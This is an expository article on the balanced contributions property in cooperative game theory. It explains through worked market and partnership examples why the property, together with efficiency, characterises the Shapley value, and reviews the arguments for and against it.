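# The balanced contributions property: why two players' equal impact on each other defines the Shapley value, and why it is disputed

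## Cooperative games and the Shapley value

The balanced contributions property is a condition on how a group should divide what its members earn together. For any two members, the amount the first would lose if the second left must equal the amount the second would lose if the first left. The economist Roger Myerson published the condition in 1980 and showed that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies it and pays out everything the group earns. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had derived this rule in 1953 from quite different premises. The condition is disputed because it requires a partner who brings in most of the business and one who brings in little to lose equally by parting, and many economists see no reason for this.

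The balanced contributions property belongs to cooperative game theory, which starts from what each group of players could earn and leaves out who makes which offer to whom and when. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, distinguishes using the theory to predict what the players will end up with from using it to recommend a division, usually by writing down principles and working out which rules satisfy them. Most arguments about balanced contributions concern which division to recommend, though bargaining strength keeps coming up in them.

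### Games, worths and subgames

A transferable-utility game consists of a set of players and a number v(S) for every group S of them. This number, called the group's worth, is what the group can earn without the other players. A player's stand-alone worth is what that player can earn alone. Below, v(12) is the worth of the group made up of players 1 and 2.

This report uses two small games as examples. In the market game, player 1 owns an item that she has no use for, and players 2 and 3 would each get a benefit of 1 from having it. The seller and either buyer can therefore create a benefit of 1 together, and the other buyer adds nothing because there is only one item. So v(12) = v(13) = v(123) = 1, and every other group has a worth of 0.

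In the partnership game, a senior partner (player 1) earns 80 alone, and two juniors (players 2 and 3) earn 20 each alone. The senior and either junior together earn 160. The two juniors together earn 40, the same as they earn separately. All three together earn 240.

"Transferable utility" means that a group can divide its worth among its members however it likes, so the senior and a junior could split their 160 as 100 and 60, or as 155 and 5. This requires something like money. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, stated that giving each group a single number assumes that the players measure their gains on one scale, that they can pass those gains to each other freely, and that the group can secure its worth whatever the outsiders do. If a junior who left the firm could open a rival office and take clients with him, v(12) would depend on what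 he did next, and the model would need more than one number for that group.

A subgame is the game that remains, with worths unchanged, when some players leave. In the market game, the seller and one buyer have 1 to share if buyer 3 leaves, but the two buyers have nothing to buy if the seller leaves.

A value is a rule that assigns a payoff to every player in every game, including subgames. For example, splitting v(N), the worth of the whole group N, equally is a value, and it would pay each partner 80. A value is efficient if the payoffs add up to v(N), as 80 + 80 + 80 = 240 does here. Serrano points out that the name is slightly misleading. If the players could earn more in total by splitting into two groups, sharing out v(N) would not be efficient in the ordinary sense. This problem does not arise in either example game, because the players do best by all staying together.

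### The Shapley value by orders of arrival

A player's marginal contribution to a group is the amount by which the group's worth rises when the player joins. Junior 3 adds 20 to junior 2, because v(23) − v(2) = 40 − 20, but he adds 80 to the senior, because v(13) − v(1) = 160 − 80. Marginal contributions depend on who is already in the group, which makes them an awkward basis for pay. If each partner received what the firm would lose by their departure, the senior would get 200 and the juniors 80 each, for a total of 360, but the firm's income is only 240.

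Shapley's way round this is to let the players arrive one at a time, pay each of them the marginal contribution to those already present, and average over all possible orders. In any single order the payments add up to the worth of the whole group, so the averages do too. With three players there are six orders:

| Order of arrival | Market game: payments to 1, 2, 3 | Partnership game: payments to 1, 2, 3 |
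|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 80, 80, 80 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 80, 80, 80 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 140, 20, 80 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 200, 20, 20 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 140, 80, 20 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 200, 20, 20 |
| Average | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 140, 50, 50 |

In the market game, the seller collects the whole gain when at least one buyer arrives before her, which happens in four of the six orders. A buyer collects it only when the seller arrives first and that buyer arrives second, which happens in one order.

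Written as a formula for n players, the payoff of player i is

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})\bigr].$$

The sum runs over every group S that contains i. The term in square brackets is i's marginal contribution to the rest of S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which the other members of S, and no one else, arrive before i. For the seller, the groups 12 and 13 each have weight 1/6 and the group 123 has weight 1/3. Her marginal contribution is 1 in each case, so her value is again 2/3.

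The market game is also the smallest unbalanced case of a market that Shapley analyzed in 1967. Some traders hold a left glove, others hold a right glove, and only a pair can be sold, for a dollar. With one left glove and two right gloves, the Shapley value gives 0.667 to the left-glove holder and 0.167 to each of the others. With one left glove and eight right gloves, the left-glove holder's payoff rises to 0.889. It stays below 1 however many right gloves there are, so the right-glove holders always get something.

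### The same payoffs by dividends

There is a second route to the Shapley value, due to the economist John Harsanyi, and most of the rival rules later in the story branch off from it. The idea is to split the worth of every group into the part that its smaller subgroups already account for and the part that is new. The new part is the group's Harsanyi dividend. Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016), in *The proportional Shapley value and an application*, define it step by step, starting with single players:

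$$\Delta(S)=v(S)-\sum_{T\subsetneq S}\Delta(T).$$

A single player's dividend is their stand-alone worth. A pair's dividend is its surplus, the joint worth minus the two stand-alone worths. The dividend of a group of three is the group's worth minus the dividends of its three members and its three pairs.

In the partnership game, the single players have dividends of 80, 20 and 20. Each pair of the senior and a junior has a dividend of 160 − 80 − 20 = 60, and the pair of juniors has a dividend of 0. These dividends add up to 80 + 20 + 20 + 60 + 60 = 240, the worth of the group of three, so that group's own dividend is 0. All the gains from cooperation in this firm therefore arise between the senior and each junior separately.

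In the market game, each single player has a dividend of 0, the seller has a dividend of 1 with each buyer, and the two buyers have a dividend of 0 with each other. The dividend of all three is then 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The negative dividend corrects a double count, because each buyer can create a gain of 1 with the seller but the item can be sold only once.

The Shapley value splits every dividend equally among the members of the group that generates it. The senior gets her own 80 plus half of each dividend of 60, which is 140, and each junior gets 20 + 30 = 50. The seller gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each buyer gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. These shares equal the averages from the table because, when players arrive one at a time, a group's dividend appears when its last member arrives, and each member is equally likely to be last across all orders.

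Put this way, the Shapley value visibly depends on a choice to split the partnership surplus of 60 equally between someone who earns 80 alone and someone who earns 20 alone. Béal and colleagues instead split it in proportion to those stand-alone worths, and weighted versions of the Shapley value split it by weights fixed in advance.

### The core

Another tradition looks for divisions that give no group a reason to leave. The core is the set of divisions under which no group could earn more by itself than its members receive. The division (140, 50, 50) is in the core of the partnership game. The senior and a junior together receive 190 and could earn only 160 by leaving, the two juniors together receive 100 and could earn only 40, and nobody could do better alone.

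In the market game, the Shapley payoffs lie outside the core, because the seller and buyer 2 together receive 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6 but could make 1 without buyer 3. The core here gives everything to the seller. The two games differ in whether a player's marginal contribution ever shrinks as the group gets larger. In the partnership game it never does. Theorists call such games convex, and Manea (2017), in *Cooperative Games*, shows that the Shapley value of any convex game lies in the core. In the market game, buyer 3's marginal contribution shrinks from 1 when joining the seller alone to 0 when joining the seller and buyer 2.

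The core cannot simply replace a value, because it may contain many divisions or none. If any two of three players can seize a dollar, the core is empty, because under every division some pair holds less than the whole dollar and could do better by excluding the third player. The Shapley value gives each player a third of the dollar.

### Shapley's axioms and the trouble with additivity

Shapley did not begin from orders of arrival. He set out principles, or axioms, that a value should obey, and proved that only one value obeys them all. Textbooks usually give four:

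- Efficiency: the payoffs add up to the worth of the whole group.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group, as the two juniors do, receive the same payoff.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- Additivity: if two games with the same players are added together, worth by worth, each player's payoff in the combined game is the sum of that player's payoffs in the two games.

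(In the 1953 version, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* sets it out, there are three, because a single axiom does the work of both efficiency and null player.)

The proof uses the dividends, which split the market game into a sum of three simpler games. In the first, a group earns 1 if it contains players 1 and 2, and 0 otherwise. Buyer 3 is a null player and gets nothing, while players 1 and 2 are interchangeable and get 1/2 each. The second game is the same with buyer 3 in place of buyer 2. In the third, only the full group earns anything, and it earns −1, so each player gets −1/3. By additivity, each player's payoff in the market game is the sum of their payoffs in these three games, which gives 2/3 to player 1 and 1/6 to each buyer. Every game can be split in exactly one way into games like these, with the dividends as multipliers, so the four axioms determine every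 payoff in every game.

Efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom determine the payoffs in each piece. Only additivity extends these payoffs to the game the players are actually in, and without it the other three axioms allow very different rules. One such rule divides the total equally among all players who are not null. It would pay each member of the partnership 80, exactly what the senior earns alone.

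Yet additivity is the hardest of the four to defend as a principle of fair division. Suppose the same three people are in both example games at once. Additivity fixes the senior's total at 140 + 2/3, even if she might use her position as seller to gain more in the partnership talks. Manea makes the general point that people may behave in a combined game in ways they would not in either game alone. Serrano writes that additivity has the least normative content of Shapley's axioms and serves to keep the calculation simple.

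Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, reasonably replies that additivity can be read in terms of averages. If a coin toss will decide which of two games the players face, each player can expect the average of their values in the two games, and doubling the stakes turns that average into a sum. This gives additivity a meaning, but it assumes that a deal struck before the toss would give the same result, on average, as deals struck after it. A player who is weak in one game and strong in the other may have good reason to prefer one timing to the other.

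Neyman (1989) proved in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that, for any given game, it is enough to apply the axioms to that game's subgames and to the games formed by adding and subtracting them. The comparison therefore need not involve unrelated games, though it still involves sums and differences that nobody is playing.

Peyton Young removed additivity in 1985. He kept efficiency and symmetry, and also required that a player whose marginal contributions are the same in two games receive the same payoff in both. The Shapley value is again the only rule that meets these conditions, which together imply the null-player axiom and additivity. Pay according to marginal contribution has a long history in economics, so Young's requirement is far easier to argue for than additivity. But it also compares a game with any other in which a player's marginal contributions are the same, however differently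 the other players fare. Myerson's condition compares a game only with the subgames that remain when one player leaves.

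## The balanced contributions condition and the proof that it yields the Shapley value

Let f be a value. Player i's payoff is f_i(N) in the whole game and f_i(N∖j) in the subgame that remains when player j leaves. The value has balanced contributions if, in every game and for every two players i and j,

$$f_i(N)-f_i(N\setminus j)=f_j(N)-f_j(N\setminus i).$$

The left side is the impact of j on i, the amount i would lose if j left, and the right side is the impact of i on j. Myerson called the left side j's contribution to i, hence the condition's name. A subgame is itself a game, so the condition also applies to the players who remain after someone leaves.

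With two players, the condition reduces to the familiar rule of splitting the surplus equally. If one player leaves, an efficient value gives the other their stand-alone worth, so the condition requires both to gain the same amount over what they could earn alone. The senior partner and one junior have a surplus of 60, so they get 80 + 30 = 110 and 20 + 30 = 50.

This table lists the Shapley payoffs in both example games and their subgames, with a dash for a player who has left.

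| Players present | Market game: payoffs to 1, 2, 3 | Partnership game: payoffs to 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 140, 50, 50 |
| 1, 2 | 1/2, 1/2, – | 110, 50, – |
| 1, 3 | 1/2, –, 1/2 | 110, –, 50 |
| 2, 3 | –, 0, 0 | –, 20, 20 |
| One player alone | 0 | 80 for player 1, 20 for player 2 or 3 |

In the partnership game, the senior's payoff falls from 140 to 110 if a junior leaves, and that junior's payoff falls from 50 to 20 if the senior leaves. Each loses 30. The juniors have no impact on each other, because each gets 50 whether or not the other is there.

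In the market game, the seller's payoff falls from 2/3 to 1/2 if buyer 3 leaves, and buyer 3's payoff falls from 1/6 to 0 if the seller leaves. The condition compares absolute losses, so it is satisfied because each loses 1/6, even though this is a quarter of the seller's payoff and all of buyer 3's. The condition also requires players who harm each other to do so equally. The two buyers are rivals, and if one leaves, the other's payoff rises from 1/6 to 1/2, so each buyer's presence reduces the other's payoff by 1/3.

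The impacts stay equal when the market has more buyers. In *Applied cooperative game theory*, Wiese (2010) worked through the glove version of the same market with four buyers. The seller gets 4/5 and each buyer gets 1/20. If one buyer leaves, the seller gets 3/4, so she loses 1/20, the same amount that buyer would lose if the seller left.

Many simple rules fail the test. Suppose the partners always divide their income equally, so that each gets 80. If a junior leaves, the senior and the other junior split 160, so the senior still gets 80. If the senior leaves, the juniors split 40 and get 20 each. A junior's impact on the senior is 0, while the senior's impact on a junior is 60.

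### Why the Shapley value satisfies the condition

The proof uses the Shapley value's equal split of every Harsanyi dividend. A group's dividend depends only on the worths of that group and its subgroups, so it stays the same when an outsider leaves. If player j leaves, player i therefore keeps her share of every dividend from groups without j, and loses her share of every dividend from groups that contain them both:

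$$\phi_i(N)-\phi_i(N\setminus j)=\sum_{S\ni i,j}\frac{\Delta(S)}{|S|}.$$

Swapping i and j doesn't change the right-hand side, so i's impact on j equals j's impact on i. The senior and a junior have a dividend of 60 as a pair, and the whole firm has a dividend of 0, so their impact on each other is 60/2 = 30. For the seller and a buyer, it is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. For the two buyers, it is −1/3, because the only coalition containing both of them with a nonzero dividend is the full group, whose dividend is −1.

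Myerson proved the same thing with worths. In the notation used here, his argument gives

$$\phi_i(N)-\phi_i(N\setminus j)=\sum_{S\ni i,j}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\Bigl[v(S)-v(S\setminus i)-v(S\setminus j)+v(S\setminus\{i,j\})\Bigr].$$

The square bracket measures how much more i adds to a group when j is already in it. This equals how much more j adds when i is already in it, since both are calculated from the same four worths. For example, buyer 2 adds 1 to the seller alone but 0 to the seller and buyer 3, so the bracket for the full group is −1. The weight of that group is 1/3, and the bracket for the group of two buyers is 0, so the buyers' impact on each other is −1/3. The impact is positive between players who make each other more productive and negative between players who can replace each other.

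### Why no other efficient value does

Now suppose that some value f is efficient and has balanced contributions. When player i leaves, the worth of the group falls by v(N) − v(N∖i). Since f pays out exactly the group's worth before and after, this fall must equal i's own payoff plus the sum of i's impacts on everyone else:

$$v(N)-v(N\setminus i)=f_i(N)+\sum_{j\neq i}\bigl[f_j(N)-f_j(N\setminus i)\bigr].$$

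The argument so far has used only efficiency. When the senior leaves, the firm loses her own 140 plus the 30 that each junior loses, for a total of 200. When a buyer leaves, the market loses nothing, because the other buyer's gain of 1/3 offsets the leaving buyer's own 1/6 and the seller's loss of 1/6. Casajus and Huettner (2017), in *Resolution of Solutions and the Multilinear Extension of Cooperative Games*, call a player's own payoff the direct contribution and the total that the others lose when the player leaves the indirect contribution.

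Balanced contributions then allows a substitution. The impact of i on j equals the impact of j on i, so each bracket becomes f_i(N) − f_i(N∖j). Player i's payoff in the whole game now appears n times, once on its own and once for each of the other players. Collecting these terms gives

$$n\,f_i(N)=v(N)-v(N\setminus i)+\sum_{j\neq i}f_i(N\setminus j).$$

Apart from worths, the right side contains only payoffs in games with one player fewer. In a one-player game, efficiency fixes the payoff at the player's stand-alone worth. The equation then fixes every payoff in two-player games, then in three-player games, and so on. Therefore at most one value can meet both conditions, and the Shapley value does.

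In the partnership game, the senior and junior 2 come first:

- 2f₁ = 160 − 20 + 80 = 220, so the senior gets 110.
- 2f₂ = 160 − 80 + 20 = 100, so the junior gets 50.

The senior and junior 3 on their own also get 110 and 50, and the two juniors on their own get 20 each. For the whole firm, the senior's equation is 3f₁ = 240 − 40 + 110 + 110 = 420, so the senior gets 140. Junior 2's equation is 3f₂ = 240 − 160 + 50 + 20 = 150, so junior 2 gets 50.

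Béal and colleagues attribute this recursion to Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen, who published it in 1989. It can also be interpreted using random orders of arrival, in which each of the n players is equally likely to arrive last. If i arrives last, i receives v(N) − v(N∖i). If another player j does, i receives its payoff from the game without j. Averaging these n cases gives the recursion divided by n.

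The Shapley value must still be shown to satisfy the condition, because the uniqueness proof does not establish this. With three players, balanced contributions gives three equations, one for each pair, and efficiency gives a fourth, but there are only three unknown payoffs. The recursion adds equations together, and payoffs can satisfy the sum without satisfying each equation.

The system has a solution because players in two-player games split the surplus equally. Rearranged, the condition fixes the gap between two players' payoffs at f₁(N) − f₂(N) = f₁(N∖2) − f₂(N∖1). The senior must get 110 − 20 = 90 more than each junior, and the juniors must get equal amounts, which is consistent. In general, when two players split a surplus equally, the gap between their payoffs equals the gap between their stand-alone worths, and these gaps sum to zero around any three players. If pairs divided their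 surpluses in some other way, the three required gaps could contradict each other, and no division among three players would then satisfy the condition.

The result also depends heavily on how the seller and a single buyer split the gain. Suppose the seller took the whole gain of 1 when facing one buyer, and the condition applied only to the game with both buyers. Her payoff minus 1 would then have to equal each buyer's payoff minus 0. Since the three payoffs must sum to 1, she would get 1 and the buyers nothing. She gets 2/3 instead because the condition also applies to the game with one buyer, where it gives the buyer half.

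### The potential

The partners' marginal contributions to the whole firm add up to more than it earns. In *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, Mas-Colell and Hart (1989) still paid each player a marginal contribution, but measured it with a function P instead of v. P assigns one number to every game, equals 0 when there are no players, and is defined so that the differences P(N) − P(N∖i), summed over all players i, always equal v(N). They proved that exactly one such function exists, which they called the potential, and that the difference for player i is i's Shapley value.

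The existence proof takes one line, as Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, presents it. The requirement that the differences add up to v(N) is the same as

$$P(N)=\frac{1}{n}\Bigl[v(N)+\sum_{i\in N}P(N\setminus i)\Bigr],$$

and this equation produces the potential of every game from the potentials of smaller games. In the partnership game, the single players have potentials of 80, 20 and 20. The senior and a junior have (160 + 80 + 20)/2 = 130, the two juniors have (40 + 20 + 20)/2 = 40, and the whole firm has (240 + 130 + 130 + 40)/3 = 180. The senior's payoff is 180 − 40 = 140, and each junior's is 180 − 130 = 50. In the market game, the potential is 2/3 for all three players, 1/2 for the seller and one buyer, and 0 for the two buyers.

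A value that comes from a potential P has balanced contributions, because the impact of j on i is P(N) − P(N∖i) − P(N∖j) + P(N∖{i,j}), which stays the same when i and j are swapped.

The converse also holds, and an example helps show why. Suppose the partners join the firm one at a time, and we add up what each newcomer would receive under a given value in the firm as it then stands. Under the Shapley value, the payoffs are 80, 50 and 50 if the senior joins first, and 20, 20 and 140 if the senior joins last. Both orders total 180. Under equal division, the total is 80 + 80 + 80 = 240 if the senior joins first, but 20 + 20 + 80 = 120 if the senior joins last.

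Swapping two neighbours in the order leaves the total unchanged exactly when their impacts on each other are equal. Such swaps can turn any order into any other, so under balanced contributions the total is the same for every order. This total is the potential. Casajus and Huettner list balanced contributions, this independence of order, and the existence of a potential as equivalent properties of a value.

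Hart introduces the potential as a technical tool, but it also has a concrete meaning, which André Casajus found in 2014 and which *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities* (Casajus, Funaki and Huettner, 2025) describes. The potential is the total income that the players could expect if chance sorted them into separate groups. Players arrive one at a time, and each newcomer is equally likely to start a new group or to join the group of any particular person already there. The three partners all end up together, earning 240, with probability 1/3. Each of the other four ways to split them up has probability 1/6. Their total income is 180 if either junior is left out, 120 if the senior is left out, and 120 if everyone works alone. The average, and so the potential, is 80 + 30 + 30 + 20 + 20 = 180. Each partner's Shapley value is the amount by which their presence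 raises this average.

### What efficiency contributes

Balanced contributions alone allows many allocation rules. A rule that gives every player zero satisfies it. So does a rule that gives each player their stand-alone worth, because no player's departure then changes anyone else's payoff.

The rule that pays each partner what the firm would lose without them also satisfies the balanced contributions condition, although the firm cannot afford it. Without junior 3, the senior's pay would fall from 200 to 160 − 20 = 140, and without the senior, junior 3's pay would fall from 80 to 20, so both would lose 60. The potential for this rule is the worth v.

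A better-known example is the Banzhaf value, which theorists often use to measure voting power. It averages a player's marginal contributions with equal weight on every group the player could join, while the Shapley value puts equal weight on every order of arrival. In the market game, Wiese calculates that the Banzhaf value gives the seller 3/4 and each buyer 1/4. These payoffs add up to 5/4, although the item is worth only 1. With only one buyer, the seller and the buyer get 1/2 each. The seller and buyer 3 each lose 1/4 if the other leaves, and each buyer gains 1/4 if the other buyer leaves. In the partnership game, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same, because both divide the dividends of single players and pairs in the same way and the firm has no dividend that only the three partners together generate.

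Abe and Nakada (2021) show in *Potentials and Solutions of Cooperative Games* how large this family is. For any choice of numbers γ(S), one for each group S, consider the value that pays player i the sum of γ(S)[v(S) − v(S∖i)] over all groups that contain i. This value has a potential, the sum of γ(S)v(S) over all groups, so it has balanced contributions. Because the numbers can differ between groups of the same size, such a value can pay two identical players differently. Balanced contributions therefore does not imply symmetry, which enters through efficiency because efficiency makes every player start from their own stand-alone worth.

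Sánchez (1997), in *Balanced contributions axiom in the solution of cooperative games*, and Calvo Ramón and Santos (1997), in *Potentials in cooperative TU-games*, show exactly how these values relate to the Shapley value. Any value f turns a game into a new game, in which the worth of each group S is the total that f gives its members when only they are playing. The value f has balanced contributions if and only if it gives the players of every game the Shapley value of the corresponding new game.

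One direction follows from the uniqueness proof, because the values f assigns to the members of each group add up to that group's worth in the new game, so f is efficient in it. The other holds because the Shapley value has balanced contributions in every game. In the market game, the Banzhaf values add up to 5/4 for all three players, 1 for the seller with either buyer, and 0 for every other group. The dividend of the full group in the new game is therefore 5/4 − 1 − 1 = −3/4. The seller's Shapley value in the new game is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4, and each buyer's is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, which match their Banzhaf values in the market game.

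Balanced contributions thus determines how the players divide a total, and efficiency determines which total they divide. The same reasoning applies when the players would earn more by splitting up than by staying together. If a value gives the members of each group, in total, the most they could earn by splitting up, then balanced contributions makes it the Shapley value of the game whose worths are these maximum totals.

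### The 1980 paper

Myerson's theorem first appeared in a more general and less familiar form in *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules*, which he wrote while visiting the University of Bielefeld's centre for interdisciplinary research. The *International Journal of Game Theory* received the paper in May 1979 and published it in 1980.

The paper is about how payoffs depend on who meets whom. A conference is any group of two or more players who might meet to plan together, and a conference structure is a list of such groups. An allocation rule gives each player a payoff for every conference structure. When a chain of overlapping conferences connects a set of players, the rule must leave no way to make all of them better off.

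Myerson's main condition was fairness, under which cancelling a conference changes all its members' payoffs by the same amount. A player can also threaten to quit all their conferences at once, and balanced contributions is the corresponding condition for that threat. Myerson proved that exactly one allocation rule is fair and that it is also the only rule with balanced contributions. The Shapley value of an ordinary game appears only in a corollary, for the case where all conferences take place and utility is transferable. Casajus and colleagues, like most later writers, state the theorem directly for games and subgames.

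Myerson did not assume transferable utility. In his setting, a group has a set of payoff combinations it can reach, rather than a sum to divide as it likes. The uniqueness proof above does not work there because payoffs no longer add up to a fixed total. His proof instead supposes that two different rules both have balanced contributions, and considers a smallest group for which they differ. The rules agree on all smaller groups, so the condition forces the difference between them to be the same for every member of this group. One rule therefore gives every member more than the other does, so the lower payoffs are less than the group could have had.

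An example that Myerson took from the economist Alvin Roth shows a drawback of the wider setting. Players 1 and 2 can get 1/2 each by cooperating. Either can instead cooperate with player 3, and then gets at most 1/4 while player 3 can get up to 3/4. All three together can only choose one of these pairings or draw lots between them, and a player alone gets 0. Roth argued that the outcome should be 1/2, 1/2 and 0, because players 1 and 2 can secure it without player 3 and no other outcome is better for either of them.

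Myerson's rule gives 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6. Player 2 would get 1/2 if player 3 left, and player 3 would get 1/4 if player 2 left, so each one's presence lowers the other's payoff by 1/12. Myerson defended this outcome by pointing out that neither player 1 nor player 2 would want to be the first to stop talking to player 3. If player 2 stopped while player 1 kept talking to player 3, player 2's payoff would fall from 5/12 to 1/3.

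One objection is that player 3 gets only 1/4 in the game with player 1, though he could have 3/4 without reducing her payoff. The equal-gains condition limits him to 1/4 because that is the most she can get. Myerson answered that this waste depends on player 3 having nothing at all to offer player 1. If giving up some of his payoff could raise hers even slightly above 1/4, the rule's payoffs would change only slightly and would waste nothing in the strict sense. This is correct but only partly answers the objection, because player 3 would still give up nearly 1/2 so that player 1 could gain almost nothing.

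With transferable utility the problem disappears, since the two could share the extra 1/2. The condition still compares one player's gain with another's, and Myerson allowed weights on the players' gains for cases where no common scale, such as money, makes that comparison meaningful. He wanted the gains to be equal because of what he called the equal-gains principle, which holds that two people who cooperate should benefit equally.

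## Arguments for equal mutual impact

Myerson presented the equal-gains principle as common sense. People appeal to it when they say that someone owes them a favour because they have done more for that person than that person has done for them. He also cited theoretical work, by himself and by the economist Ehud Kalai, on why bargainers might judge offers this way, and an early experiment that supported the idea. Casajus and colleagues, following the economist Hervé Moulin, see an advantage in balanced contributions because, unlike additivity, it is a statement about fairness between people.

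### Equal gains among three or more people

The principle is easy to apply to two people with one joint project. It is less obvious that it extends to three players, because the condition also compares people who have no project together. In the market game, for example, the two buyers only harm each other, and it is not clear why a principle about cooperation should require that harm to be equal.

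Myerson's conferences supply an answer. Suppose the seller talks to each buyer separately and the buyers never meet. If she broke off her talks with buyer 2, she and buyer 3 would get 1/2 each and buyer 2 would get nothing. Fairness requires her and buyer 2 to lose the same amount from the break, so her payoff minus 1/2 must equal buyer 2's payoff. The same goes for buyer 3, and the payoffs add up to 1, so she gets 2/3 and the buyers get 1/6 each. Each buyer's presence therefore reduces the other's payoff by 1/3, although the argument assumes nothing about how the buyers should affect each other. The equal harm between the buyers follows from equal gains between each buyer and the seller, and Myerson's theorem extends this result to every game.

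He also proved that if separate groups can always do at least as well by merging, adding a conference never lowers the payoff of anyone who takes part in it. Buyer 3 does lose when the seller starts talking to buyer 2, but buyer 3 takes no part in those talks.

Because the principle compares one person's utility with another's, Myerson conceded that the theory of individual decisions cannot justify it alone. In that theory, the numbers that represent a person's preferences have no natural unit. Doubling all of one player's numbers changes none of her choices, but it would turn equal gains into unequal ones. With the weights that he allowed for this reason, a positive number λ for each player, the condition becomes

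$$\lambda_i\,[f_i(N)-f_i(N\setminus j)]=\lambda_j\,[f_j(N)-f_j(N\setminus i)].$$

Each choice of weights gives exactly one rule, and the principle does not determine the weights.

Money gives everyone the same unit, but equal sums of money need not be equal benefits. Suppose an extra unit of income does a junior partner three times as much good as it does the senior partner. For the two to benefit equally from a surplus of 60, the senior would have to take 45 and the junior 15. Taken literally, then, equal benefit favours the person who needs the money less. Equal sums look fairer, but defending them requires a reason other than the idea that both people should be made equally better off.

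### Threats to leave

Another defence treats the condition as a balance of threats. A player who wants a larger share can threaten to leave if her departure would make another player worse off, or to persuade the rest of the group to exclude him if she would gain from his absence. He can answer the first threat if his own departure would hurt her at least as much, and the second if he would gain at least as much from her exclusion. A rule passes the test if every such threat has an answer.

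Let a be the impact of player i on player j, and b the impact of j on i. The test requires only "at least as much", but it applies in both directions, so a ≥ b and b ≥ a, and therefore a = b.

- If a is positive, i can threaten to leave, and j has an answer only if b ≥ a. Then b is positive too, so j can make the same threat, and i has an answer only if a ≥ b. Hence a = b.
- If a is negative, j gains when i is gone and can threaten to have i excluded. Player i has an answer only if −b ≥ −a. Then b is negative too, and the same threat in the other direction requires −a ≥ −b. Again a = b.
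- If a is zero, b must also be zero, since the first two cases apply equally with the players swapped.

A rule can violate balanced contributions in the market game. Suppose the seller gets everything when there are two buyers, as in the core, but splits the gain equally when there is only one. Buyer 2 can then tell the seller that without him she would get 1/2 instead of 1. She can't reply that he also gains from her presence, because he gets nothing whether she is there or not.

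This defence compares how much the players can hurt each other but leaves out what they would lose by carrying out their threats. If the senior partner left, her own payoff would fall by 60, from 140 to 80, and each junior would lose 30. If the seller left, the seller would lose 2/3 and each buyer 1/6. A junior who expects the senior to act in her own interest has no reason to pay her to stay. Two threats can be equal even when neither is believable, and it is hard to see why that equality should determine anyone's pay.

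Threats of exclusion are easier to believe, but they don't cancel as fully. If the seller turned buyer 2 away, buyer 3 would gain 1/3 and the seller would lose 1/6, so buyer 3 could compensate her and still come out ahead. Buyer 2 could make her the same kind of offer. On the balance-of-threats reading, the two buyers' threats offset each other. The seller, however, can treat them as rival bids, and bidding would push her payoff towards the whole gain of 1.

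A threat that would hurt the player who carries it out can still work if that player has committed to it in advance. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games* (2010) builds a bargaining procedure around such commitments and links it to the Shapley value when utility is transferable. The procedure was inspired by John Nash's two-player model, in which the players choose their threats. Commitment makes the threats believable, but it adds an assumption about who can commit. If the senior could sign a binding contract with another firm before the talks and the juniors could not, the senior's threat would be more believable than theirs.

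### Bargaining under a risk of breakdown

*Bargaining and Value* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1996) describes an earlier procedure in which nobody has to choose to leave, because chance can remove a player whose proposal fails. In a common version, each round a player picked at random from those remaining, with equal probability, proposes a division of what they can all earn together. The others accept or reject in turn. If everyone accepts, the talks end. If anyone rejects, there is a small probability 1 − ρ that the proposer has to leave for good and live on what he can earn alone. Then a new round begins.

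Let x_j(N) be what player j expects when all the players in N are still present. If player i's proposal fails, j can expect x_j(N) with probability ρ, and x_j(N∖i) otherwise. Player i therefore offers j exactly this average, since a lower offer would fail and a higher one would waste money:

$$\rho\,x_j(N)+(1-\rho)\,x_j(N\setminus i)=x_j(N)-(1-\rho)\bigl[x_j(N)-x_j(N\setminus i)\bigr].$$

The last bracket is i's impact on j. Each proposer can therefore offer every other player slightly less than that player expects on average, and the reduction is proportional to what that player would lose if the proposer were gone.

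The proposer keeps the rest. The others expect v(N) − x_i(N) between them if i stays and v(N∖i) if he goes, so his own share is

$$\rho\,x_i(N)+(1-\rho)\bigl[v(N)-v(N\setminus i)\bigr].$$

With n players, i makes the proposal one time in n, and each other player j makes it one time in n. Multiplying i's average payoff by n gives

$$n\,x_i(N)=n\rho\,x_i(N)+(1-\rho)\Bigl[v(N)-v(N\setminus i)+\sum_{j\neq i}x_i(N\setminus j)\Bigr].$$

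Moving the ρ term to the left and dividing by 1 − ρ removes the probability of breakdown and leaves the recursion that defines the Shapley value.

For example, if the probability of breakdown in the partnership game is 0.1, the senior, when she proposes, offers each junior 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 47 and keeps 146. When junior 2 proposes, he offers the senior 0.9 × 140 + 0.1 × 110 = 137. He offers junior 3 the full 50, because junior 3 would get 50 without him anyway, and keeps 53. The senior's average over the three possible proposers is (146 + 137 + 137)/3 = 140, and junior 2's is (47 + 53 + 50)/3 = 50. The senior and a junior each offer the other 3 less than the other's average, a tenth of their impact of 30 on each other. In the market game, the two buyers have a negative impact on each other, so a buyer who proposes has to offer the other buyer 0.2, more than the 1/6 he expects on average.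 As the risk of breakdown shrinks, so do these discounts and premiums, and every proposal approaches the Shapley value.

The proposer must also prefer making an acceptable offer to risking removal with an unacceptable one. He does if he adds at least what he is worth alone to every group, which is true in both example games.

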